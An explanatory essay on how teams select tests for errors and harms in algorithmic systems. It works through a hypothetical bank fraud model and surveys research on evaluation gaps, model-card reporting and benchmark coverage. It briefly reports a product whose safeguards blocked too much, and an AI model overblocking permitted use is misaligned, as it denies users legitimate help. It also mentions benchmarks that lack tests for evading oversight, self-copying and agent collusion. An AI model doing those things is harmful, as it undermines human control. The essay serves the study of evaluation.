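# Choosing and Prioritising Tests for Error and Harm in Algorithmic Systems

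## What is decided when an algorithmic system is tested

An algorithmic system is software that produces decisions, scores, rankings or text for people and institutions to act on, along with the staff and procedures that use those outputs. Banks use such systems to stop suspicious payments, lenders use them to screen applicants, and shops use them to pick advertisements. Many contain a model, a component that has learned its behaviour from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Testing a system means running all or part of it on a set of cases and comparing the results with a standard. No team can test everything, so somebody has to decide which tests to run (test selection), and in what order and with how much effort to run them (test prioritisation).

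A hypothetical bank uses a system to screen 1,000,000 payments a month. A model scores each payment for signs of fraud, and the system blocks the ones that look suspicious. The bank has two candidate models and wants to know which is better.

### Four decisions behind a test result

A team cannot test whether a system is "better" until it defines the term more precisely. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who build products on large language models, distinguishes four decisions that people often conflate when they discuss testing. The construct is the quality the team wants to assess, such as fairness or reliability. The measurement is the procedure that makes this quality observable. A metric is a measurement that produces a number by a fixed rule. The criterion is the threshold that separates an acceptable result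 from an unacceptable one.

The bank's construct might be "leaves honest customers alone". To measure it, investigators could check which of a month's blocked payments were genuine, or the bank could interview the customers it had blocked. The bank can use the investigators' counts in a metric, such as the share of genuine payments that the system blocks. The interviews are also a measurement, but they produce no number and so no metric. If the bank then requires the share to stay below 0.3%, it has set a criterion.

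A team can get any one of these right and another wrong. In an example from van der Maden and colleagues, a team might measure helpfulness by the rate of completed tasks, a satisfaction score or a rating of quality, and each leaves out something that the others include. They also describe an earlier study in which practitioners were asked about their quality goals and talked about perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The practitioners had named a metric without defining the construct it was meant to measure.

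Testers usually need to clarify what they want to measure before they choose how to measure it. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) borrows a distinction from political science between a background concept, the loose cluster of things people mean by a word, and a systematised concept, one explicit definition. "Treating customers fairly" could mean blocking the same share of genuine payments in every group of customers, releasing wrongly blocked money equally fast, or giving everyone a person to talk to. Choosing among these definitions doesn't require statistics. According to the paper, one advantage of separating this step from measurement is that people with different kinds of expertise can join the discussion.

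Choosing criteria also involves judgement. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify what level is acceptable.

### The bank's two models in numbers

Of the bank's 1,000,000 monthly payments, 2,000 are fraudulent and 998,000 are genuine. Model A catches 1,200 frauds and wrongly blocks 1,000 genuine payments. Model B catches 1,600 frauds and wrongly blocks 5,000 genuine payments. Each payment belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it was fraudulent and whether the system blocked it. The last column shows the results of blocking no payments.

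| Cell | Model A | Model B | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blocked (true positive) | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Fraud, allowed (false negative) | 800 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Genuine, blocked (false positive) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Genuine, allowed (true negative) | 997,000 | 993,000 | 998,000 |

Four standard metrics come straight from these counts.

| Metric | Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
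| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all payments | 99.82% | 99.46% |
| Precision | Frauds blocked ÷ all payments blocked | 54.5% | 24.2% |
| Recall | Frauds blocked ÷ all frauds | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0.37 |

For Model A, accuracy is (1,200 + 997,000) ÷ 1,000,000, precision is 1,200 ÷ 2,200 and recall is 1,200 ÷ 2,000. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two, so F1 is high only when both are high.

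Both models have high accuracy, but so would a system that blocked no payments. Because almost every payment is genuine, that system would score 99.80% without catching any fraud, which is higher than Model B and only 0.02 percentage points below Model A. It would make 2,000 errors, all of them missed frauds. Model A makes 1,800 errors and Model B makes 5,400, counting both missed frauds and blocked genuine payments.

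Fraud is even rarer among real card payments than at the invented bank, where the rate is 0.2%. In their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) put it at between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments by number in the half-years from 2022 to 2024. At a rate of 0.015%, a system that blocked nothing would be 99.985% accurate.

Model A has higher accuracy, precision and F1, while Model B has higher recall. Only Model A meets the bank's proposed limit of blocking no more than 0.3% of genuine payments. It blocks 0.10%, and Model B blocks 0.50%. If the limit were 1%, the same two models would both pass.

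Switching from Model A to Model B would stop 400 more frauds a month and block 4,000 more genuine payments, ten for every extra fraud caught. Whether that is better for customers depends on what happens to the people in each cell of the table, including how much money each kind of error costs them, which the table doesn't show. Accuracy and F1 both give a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment the same weight, which is a strong assumption to adopt by default.

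### Errors, hazards and harms

An error is an output that is wrong by the standard the test uses. Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, argues that algorithmic mistakes are "not found but made", because people decide how broadly to define the system and what would count as success. In one of the essay's cases, the airline TUI's software classed passengers registered as "Miss" as children and entered them at about 77 pounds each, though many were adult women who should have been entered at about 152. An engineer checking the code against its own rules might miss this error, which a check of the aircraft's weight would reveal.

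Harm is an adverse effect on a person or group that results from the system's use. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) refers to "adverse lived experiences", which places harm in people's lives rather than in the system's output. Consumer harm affects people who use a product or are subject to its decisions, and does not include the firm's losses.

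An error may do no harm. If the bank blocks a genuine payment and the customer releases it with one tap a few seconds later, the test still counts a false positive, though the block has done little harm. In a similar case, the bank Kroo flagged a genuine payment as potentially fraudulent, and manual intervention resolved the problem. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against financial firms, would not say that the customer had been treated unfairly. Another complaint to the ombudsman concerned the bank Monzo, which in November 2025 stopped a company's £2,900 payment to its own account elsewhere for further checks. The company's director said the delay had kept him from paying for a flight, which would now cost £300 more. Both payments would count as false positives in the table.

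Harm can also follow from a correct output. Suppose a caller posing as the police persuades a customer to transfer her savings. The bank's identity check correctly confirms that the account holder is making the payment, but she still loses her money. Such losses are common. Users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying, according to a press release from the EBA (2025). A bank that defined fraud as "someone else used the account" would count those payments as true negatives. Shelby and colleagues give an example without deception, in which a shop used analytics to infer correctly that a man's daughter was pregnant before he knew.

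An error can lead to a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The term comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is a hazard even if the wind carries the cloud away from people and nobody is harmed. Engineers can do something about the release, but they cannot control the wind. At the bank, a hazard might be that customers cannot reach their own money and have no quick way to get it released. A customer in that position can wait on most days, but she may not be able to when her rent is due. Leveson and Thomas would not count "the model misclassifies a payment" as a hazard, because they treat failures of single components as possible causes of hazards.

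Usage varies somewhat between fields. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which defines terms for governments, draws the same line between potential and actual harm, but it calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard" and one that does an "AI incident".

### Five types of harm

A team testing for harm needs some idea of what to look for. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five types. The examples below all come from their review.

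| Type | What the system does | Consumer example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Withholds resources, opportunities or information from marginalised groups | Lending systems wrongly deny mortgages to people of colour when compared with white applicants |
| Representational | Reinforces unjust hierarchies between social groups | Searches for Black-identifying first names bring up a larger share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" |
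| Quality of service | Works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Damages relations between people, or a person's privacy, control or well-being | A woman who has had a miscarriage keeps receiving advertisements for maternity clothes and cannot tell the app to stop |
| Social system | Makes society more unequal or less stable, including in how knowledge spreads | People rely on information that algorithms select, without understanding how the selection limits what they see |

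One system can cause several of these types of harm at once. If Model B's 5,000 wrong blocks mostly affected customers from one ethnic minority, those customers would suffer a quality-of-service harm, and any who lost a tenancy because their deposit was late would also suffer an allocative harm.

Shelby and colleagues define allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms by how a system treats social groups. A £300 loss that could have fallen on any of a bank's customers does not fit neatly under those headings, although it is an ordinary consumer harm. They do not present their list of harms as complete. Their sources are mainly academic and reflect mostly Eurocentric views, and they warn that any taxonomy can draw attention away from harms outside it.

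### The model and the system around it

The four-cell table describes what a model does with payments. A customer also deals with the message announcing the block, the telephone line, the staff who answer it and the rules they follow. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish model-level evaluation, which tests the model's own capabilities, from product-level evaluation, which tests the complete product in its context of use. The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to include in the system the parts over which its designers have some control, and by that rule the bank's telephone line is part of the system.

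*Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026), a case from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, shows how much can go wrong outside a fraud detection model. A $2,000 transaction set off a bank's fraud detection on 9 August, and the bank blocked the customer's access. She confirmed the transaction by phone, and staff told her that they would restore her access. Later that day the bank blocked her card and internet banking again. She asked why, and how she could get to her money, but heard nothing until 14 August, after she had lodged a complaint. By her account, she could not pay for essential living expenses. Whether or not the original alert was justified, a test of the fraud model would not have revealed the bank's delay in answering her.

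In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour in use as a function of the model, its scaffolding (the prompts, memory, tools and interface around it) and the context (the users, task and oversight). They imagine two clinical services built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services behave differently, but no test of the model alone could distinguish them.

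A team that tested the model and the scaffolding separately and combined the results would miss any effect of the scaffolding that depends on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues found such an effect in an experiment in the same paper. They ran three leading models under four kinds of scaffolding and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding each had used. One of the four was a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. This prompt raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but made no measurable difference to another's.

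Model tests are still useful. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to argue that tests of the whole system can reveal harms in use, and that tests of components can help to find their causes. But a component test cannot replace a test of the system, because harm can arise from the way parts interact even when each part works as intended.

The two kinds of test can also give quite different results for the same product. The US standards agency NIST (2025) ran a pilot that tested chatbot applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts, red teaming had people try to break the application's rules, and field testing had people use it as they might in ordinary life. Scores ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while an application meant to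 discuss television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. Part of the difference might come from questionnaires that only the human testers filled in, but the trained annotators' ratings alone differ in the same direction for both applications. Model testing of the television application used just three prompts, so the size of its gap is not very reliable.

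## What developers test and what they leave out

Nobody keeps a complete record of the tests that developers run, so researchers count the public ones. Some count the metrics in research papers. Others go through the reports that companies issue when they release a model, or the contents of popular benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule for comparing models. Most of these counts show that developers test a model's output far more often than its effects on people. It is less certain how much the counts reveal about testing inside companies.

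### Accuracy in research papers

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on computer vision. The papers date from 2017 to 2021, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or the error rate, and 74 reported F1 or a similar score. In 175 papers, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Only 26 papers gave error bars or some other sign of how much the results might vary. Few broke their results down by group, and none analysed fairness.

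These choices suit papers that compare learning methods. Hutchinson and colleagues call such evaluations learner-centric and contrast them with application-centric evaluations, which assess how a model will work with the people and equipment around it. They worry about developers who use the research community's methods to decide whether a model is fit for use. Developers who treat accuracy as a good guide to fitness make six assumptions, which together leave eight gaps in the evaluation. The table applies them to the hypothetical bank.

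| Assumption | Gaps it opens | Questions the bank could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the consequences of using the model matter | Provenance; social responsibilities | Did the bank obtain its training data properly? Does it owe blocked customers an explanation? |
| The setting reduces to inputs and correct answers | The wider system; whether there is one correct answer | How long do customers wait on the telephone? Is a payment made under deception a fraud? |
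| Once the model has made its prediction, the details of the case no longer matter | Results for separate groups | Do wrong blocks fall mostly on certain customers? |
| Every effect fits on one numerical scale | Effects that people cannot readily compare | Can one score combine a lost tenancy and a £300 loss? |
| All errors are equally bad | Unequal harms and benefits | Is a missed fraud as bad as a wrong block? |
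| Test cases resemble cases in use | Changes in the data over time | Will fraudsters change their methods? |

Many evaluations drop only some of these assumptions. If the bank compared recall between groups of customers, it would no longer ignore the details of the case or treat all errors alike, but it would still assume that last year's payments resemble next month's.

### The 791 measures

Rismani and colleagues looked for papers that proposed ways to measure ethical qualities. They began with eleven principles that an earlier survey had drawn from AI ethics guidelines, including fairness, privacy and dignity. They searched two computing databases, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, then followed up citations and asked three experts for suggestions. They screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract, read 593 in full and kept 257, which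 contained 791 measures. Because the review stops in August 2023, it has little on tests devised for recent chatbots and agents.

For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the part of the system it assessed, any criterion, the hazard it could reveal and the type of harm that might follow. For example, if the bank compared the share of genuine payments it blocks in each ethnic group, that would be a fairness measure of the system's output. The hazard would be that the system wrongly blocks payments more often for some groups than for others, and the harm could be allocative. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and then agreed on an approach. The lead author coded most of the rest. The team acknowledges that the coding involved some subjective judgement.

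Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles make up the remaining 7.7%.

Most measures assess the technical parts of a system, with 57.3% assessing the model and 42.6% the output. Fewer assess the interaction between user and output (25.4%) or the data (16.2%). These shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts. Measures of the full system are rare, and most of those estimate energy use or emissions. Fairness measures focus even more on the technical parts, with 87.5% assessing the model or its output. This pattern suggests that the bank would find many published ways to compare blocking rates between groups, but far fewer ways to compare what happens to those groups after they ring the helpline.

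The measures are spread more evenly across the five types of harm: 29.2% cover interpersonal harm, 25.9% social system harm, 25.0% allocative harm, 13.1% representational harm and 6.7% quality-of-service harm. But coverage within a type can be narrow. Every measure of social system harm concerns either people's understanding of a system or the system's use of resources, and none concerns cultural, economic or political harm.

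Only 26.9% of the measures come with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that state one discuss where the threshold should lie. Practitioners use the 80% rule, for example, under which the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. This rule would be a poor guide for the bank. If Model B blocked 2% of genuine payments from one group and 0.4% from everyone else, 98% of that group's genuine payments would go through, compared with 99.6% of everyone else's. The first rate is more than 98% of the second, so the bank would pass easily despite blocking that group's genuine payments five times as often.

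Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to harm that users experienced, which is the review's most important finding for anyone testing for harm. One measure in the review, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It can reveal a hazard, but the score alone doesn't show whether anyone read the sentences or how they were affected. Only a few of the reviewed papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring.

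Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in 200 papers, while Rismani and colleagues found 367 fairness measures from roughly the same years. The results differ because the first team sampled ordinary research and the second looked for papers that proposed ethical measures. Together, the studies suggest that researchers had invented many fairness tests that their colleagues were not using.

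### What developers report at release

When companies release a new model, they often publish a model card or system card that sets out its intended uses, test results and limitations. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined these cards and other release reports for 186 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They also gathered 248 later sources, including academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these, developers produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers who had tested other companies' models as well as their own.

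The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the impact, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. The scores measure how fully a report describes its tests, so a badly designed test could still score 3.

The table gives the share of release reports that scored 0 on each impact and the number of outside evaluations the team found. An outside study of ten models counts as ten evaluations.

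| Impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harm | 67.2% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data and moderation workers | 91.9% | 0 |

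Outsiders concentrate on what they can test with access to the model alone, especially offensive output. They can't work out what a developer paid its content moderators, or how much computing power it used to train the model, unless the developer discloses these figures.

Developers' own evaluations scored 0.77 on average, against 2.64 for those by outsiders. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a release report scored zero for each impact it left out, while the team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these same impacts. Scores also varied widely between developers. Release reports for Google's 15 models averaged 1.30 across the seven impacts, the highest of any provider, while those for xAI's three models scored zero on all seven.

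Reporting became less detailed over time, particularly on environmental costs, where the average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 across 11 models in the third. These averages are rough because some quarters include only a few models and the mix of developers changes. But Reuel and colleagues also found a decline when they compared successive releases from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

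When developers do report on bias, they often use the same test, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA), which asks questions about ambiguous situations to see whether a model relies on stereotypes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which benchmarks from its sample appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight of the releases included MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, or its variant MMLU-Pro. Three included BBQ, which was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

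Readers of these reports can seldom check a score against someone else's. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Developers were more often the sole source for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%) than for safety tests (0.8%). In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%.

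### Which risks the benchmarks cover

Several recent reviews examine which risks the available benchmarks address. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and BBQ, with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when they assess severe, large-scale risks. A language model matched each question to the items on this list. Experts also labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the model's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

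More than 100,000 of the questions tested for hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as fact, but about 88,600 of them came from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination. BBQ supplied 96.4% of the questions on bias. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. The team also grouped the questions under the code's four main risks, counting 88.2% as relevant to harmful manipulation but only 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control.

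The finding of zero coverage applies only to the six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues first listed the benchmarks that five large developers reported using. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that is not among the six. Newer benchmarks have also filled some gaps. The six had no questions about AI systems colluding with each other, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates coverage as high for risks from multiple agents, moderate to high for autonomy and control, and low for risks from an agent's wider environment. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) indexes existing safety benchmarks under the code's four risks, though it cautions that they often capture only a narrow slice of real interactions.

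Even a benchmark on the right subject may reveal little about harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly enough to include bias and privacy. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones showed no new patterns, and they describe their counts as indicative trends.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test for risks that people already know about, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new instances of familiar problems, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely on the proportion of cases that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

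In 68% of the benchmarks, a test case is a single isolated exchange with the model, which also limits what testers can observe. The position paper *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks suit questions about a system's immediate output, such as whether an answer is correct. Evaluators would have to study the system in use to learn what people do with the answer and what happens to them later.

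### From published tests to actual practice

Firms may run tests that they don't publish, so a gap in the public record does not prove a gap in testing. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) includes a similar caveat about safeguards in its audit of public documents for 14 image and video generators. Among the generators with a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card.

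Some differences between developers may only reflect how they write their documents. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the use of safety terms in the model cards of freely downloadable models depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Many of these cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe how anyone tested for it. A reader can't tell whether the developer ran a test and didn't report it, or ran none.

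There is some evidence for both explanations. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers, one of whom said sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet those companies' release reports averaged only about 1.3 out of 3 on that subject, which suggests they test more than they publish. The same interviewee said evaluations often run only when they help a product succeed or when regulation requires them, so some of the unreported tests were probably never run.

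The research literature has the opposite weakness as a guide to practice. Rismani and colleagues counted each measure that researchers had proposed once, regardless of how many companies use it. The large share devoted to fairness is therefore poor evidence that companies test for fairness, and two-thirds of the release reports had no evaluation of bias. Gaps in the literature are somewhat better evidence of what companies leave out, because a company that wanted to test for a harm with no published measure would probably have to devise its own. Some may have done so, and the reviewers acknowledge that they will have missed unpublished measures.

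Even less is publicly known about how consumer products are tested. Reuel and colleagues excluded products built on foundation models, and none of the other counts covers the tests that a bank runs on its own fraud system. These studies would not show whether the bank interviews blocked customers every month or never looks beyond the four-cell table. To find out, researchers would have to ask the people who do the testing.

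## Why familiar tests are chosen

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Over that period, practitioners became more aware of responsible AI and companies adopted more tools and guidelines for it, but training and organisational support remained patchy.

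Most of this evidence is what people say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, while only two ran controlled experiments. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of engineers who build recommender systems at large technology companies, notes that its interviewees may have been more likely than their colleagues to think fairness "the right thing to do". Interviews are therefore good evidence of the reasons people have for choosing a test, but weaker evidence of how common each reason is, and they can't show how much any one reason changes what a team tests.

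### How product teams evaluate

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The group included data scientists, designers, engineers, researchers and marketers, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most of them built products on another company's language model instead of training their own. The researchers sorted what the practitioners did into ten activities.

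| Activity | Example | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying prompts and judging whether the answers feel right | 12 |
| Collecting user feedback | Thumbs-up buttons; watching people use the product | 17 |
| Working with experts | Lawyers check legal answers | 15 |
| Running automated tests | F1 scores; a second model that grades answers | 13 |
| Defining the qualities to assess | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
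| Choosing metrics | Picking a score that colleagues can understand | 14 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable methods | Shared test platforms; in one case, tests built from an STPA hazard analysis | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | Workshops for designers, managers and engineers | 13 |
| Recording methods | Cards that define each metric | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Making the case for money and staff | 10 |

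Some practitioners looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a full benchmark suite such as MMLU on their product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. In these teams, the familiar test is often a developer's own impression of the answers. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, because they catch qualities that metrics miss. But a developer doing these checks is still examining the system's output, and learns little about what happens to the person who relies on it.

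Teams at large companies also improvise when choosing tests. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. Of the 332 who responded, 182 went on to the questions about products built on language models. Among those who answered these questions, 46.5% said that teams select metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% that teams rely on common metrics without considering whether they fit the use. These figures are rough because the survey covered a single company and had a response rate below 3%. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation, which van der Maden and colleagues misreport as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

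### One number that colleagues can understand

A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that the team chose F1 because it was "the easiest way to have one number". In the data scientist's experience, showing people precision and recall separately did not help them understand. The team wanted a figure that colleagues could follow even if they didn't know what an F1 score was.

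One number can hide a large difference in who suffers from the errors. Suppose the hypothetical bank improved Model B so that it still caught 1,600 frauds but blocked only 2,000 genuine payments instead of 5,000. Its F1 would rise from 0.37 to 0.57, the same as Model A's. But each month it would miss half as many frauds as Model A (400 rather than 800) and block twice as many genuine payments (2,000 rather than 1,000). A manager who saw only the F1 scores would think the two models equally good.

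Teams may choose a construct, as well as a metric, because it is easy to communicate. Another interviewee held a session to settle what the team should evaluate, and found that designers, managers and engineers were "talking about completely different things". They eventually agreed on groundedness, meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer. Product managers found it the easiest quality to understand, and it was the option that colleagues "were rejecting the least". This is a reasonable way to reach agreement, but groundedness may not be what matters most to users, since an answer can be grounded in a document that is out of date.

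### Tools and data that already exist

A test is more attractive when somebody has already written the code. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to work through a task in which a hospital wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted. The ten who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness then took a tutorial on a fairness toolkit, a package of ready-made metrics and corrections, and did a second task. This time they began to discuss unfair outputs, which they had not readily done before. Some of the improvement may have come from the interview itself, since one participant credited the discussion more than the toolkit.

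The toolkits also encouraged mechanical testing. Twelve of the 30 practitioners applied every metric the toolkits offered without asking whether it suited the task. Six of the ten beginners did this, but only two of the 11 most experienced practitioners did. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits made anyone think more, or less, about harms other than an unfair distribution of outcomes.

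Labelled data also encourage the use of familiar tests. The bank's investigators already mark payments as fraudulent or genuine when they handle customers' claims, so the bank can calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1 with little extra work. Nobody records whether a blocked payment harmed the customer, for example by making her late with her rent.

Ready-made tests of harm exist too, but they often don't fit the product. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who measured harms such as stereotyping in systems built on language models. Eleven doubted the validity of public tests and datasets, and eleven found them too general for their needs, for example because the data looked nothing like customer service chats. Six worried that a model may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training.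 Some of them used a public benchmark as inspiration and wrote their own from scratch, which takes time that a team may not have.

### Harm data are costly and sensitive

To find out whether a system treats some people worse than others, a team needs to know who those people are. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies approached this problem. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held workshops in which participants from seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a metric separately for each group of people or type of case. The study predates most of today's AI products, but many of the obstacles it describes are organisational rather than technical.

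Privacy rules were one such obstacle. A participant doubted that the company had any approved way to collect the demographic data the evaluation required. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues for data instead, though one person pointed out that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". The bank would face the same difficulty in comparing how long wrongly blocked customers from different ethnic groups wait to get their money back. It might not hold data on ethnicity, and customers might reasonably object if it started asking.

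Similar rules at Microsoft prevent developers from reading much of what customers type into a product and what they get back. The rules protect customers, but they also make it harder to discover when the product has failed them. Nahar and colleagues report that one team there learned its safeguards were blocking too much when a user complained in public. Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they come only from people with the time and confidence to make them.

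Gathering evidence of harm also takes more skilled labour. Nine of the 12 practitioners in the study of representational harm said that such harm required more or different information than other harms did, and two mentioned social science expertise. Several people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found specialists expensive to recruit. One of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied had no budget for extra testing that involved collecting or labelling data.

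### Results that a team can act on

An earlier study had found that people who distrusted their metrics tended to respond by using more of them. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees instead chose a few they could use. One preferred measurements "that I can actively do something to improve". Recall is such a measurement at the bank. If Model A misses too many frauds, an engineer can lower the score at which the system blocks a payment and see recall rise the same day.

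Many evaluations of products built on language models lead to no such adjustment. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the result is vague. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted her judgement but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the structure of the conversation. In other cases the result is precise but nobody can find the cause. A score of 4.6 out of ten might come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the component that retrieves documents, or some combination of these.

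Findings that arrive late may have no effect. One interviewee described colleagues who heard about a problem shortly before release, launched anyway and said they would deal with it later. The researchers advise teams to plan the evaluation while they design the product, keep records of what they learn, and change one component at a time so they can see what each change does.

Preferring actionable results makes sense when a team is looking for its next improvement, but it can leave a serious harm untested because nobody knows how to fix it. Some practitioners who measured representational harm had colleagues who saw no value in measuring a harm they didn't know how to reduce. Yet a firm can act on a harm without knowing its technical cause, by delaying the launch, restricting what the product does or compensating the people affected. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees asked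 whether the company would withdraw a product that scored badly on groundedness, and nobody answered. The team had no criterion for making that decision, in addition to having no diagnosis of the problem.

### Launches and the firm's own losses

Teams usually earn more credit for releasing a product than for finding a reason to hold it back. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' workshops, under pressure to support many countries and languages at once, said "we are being asked to ship more faster". Another interviewee said that managers who wanted to increase market share would see little reason to prioritise disaggregated evaluation. More recently, a designer told van der Maden and colleagues that user studies mattered at the start of a project only so far as they helped it win further funding.

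Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on fairness in machine learning, from universities and industry, for *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025). They describe three constraints on evaluation in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support. These constraints lead to what the paper calls satisficing, or settling for a satisfactory result instead of an ideal one. They don't expect the constraints to disappear, and look for ways to evaluate fairness better within them.

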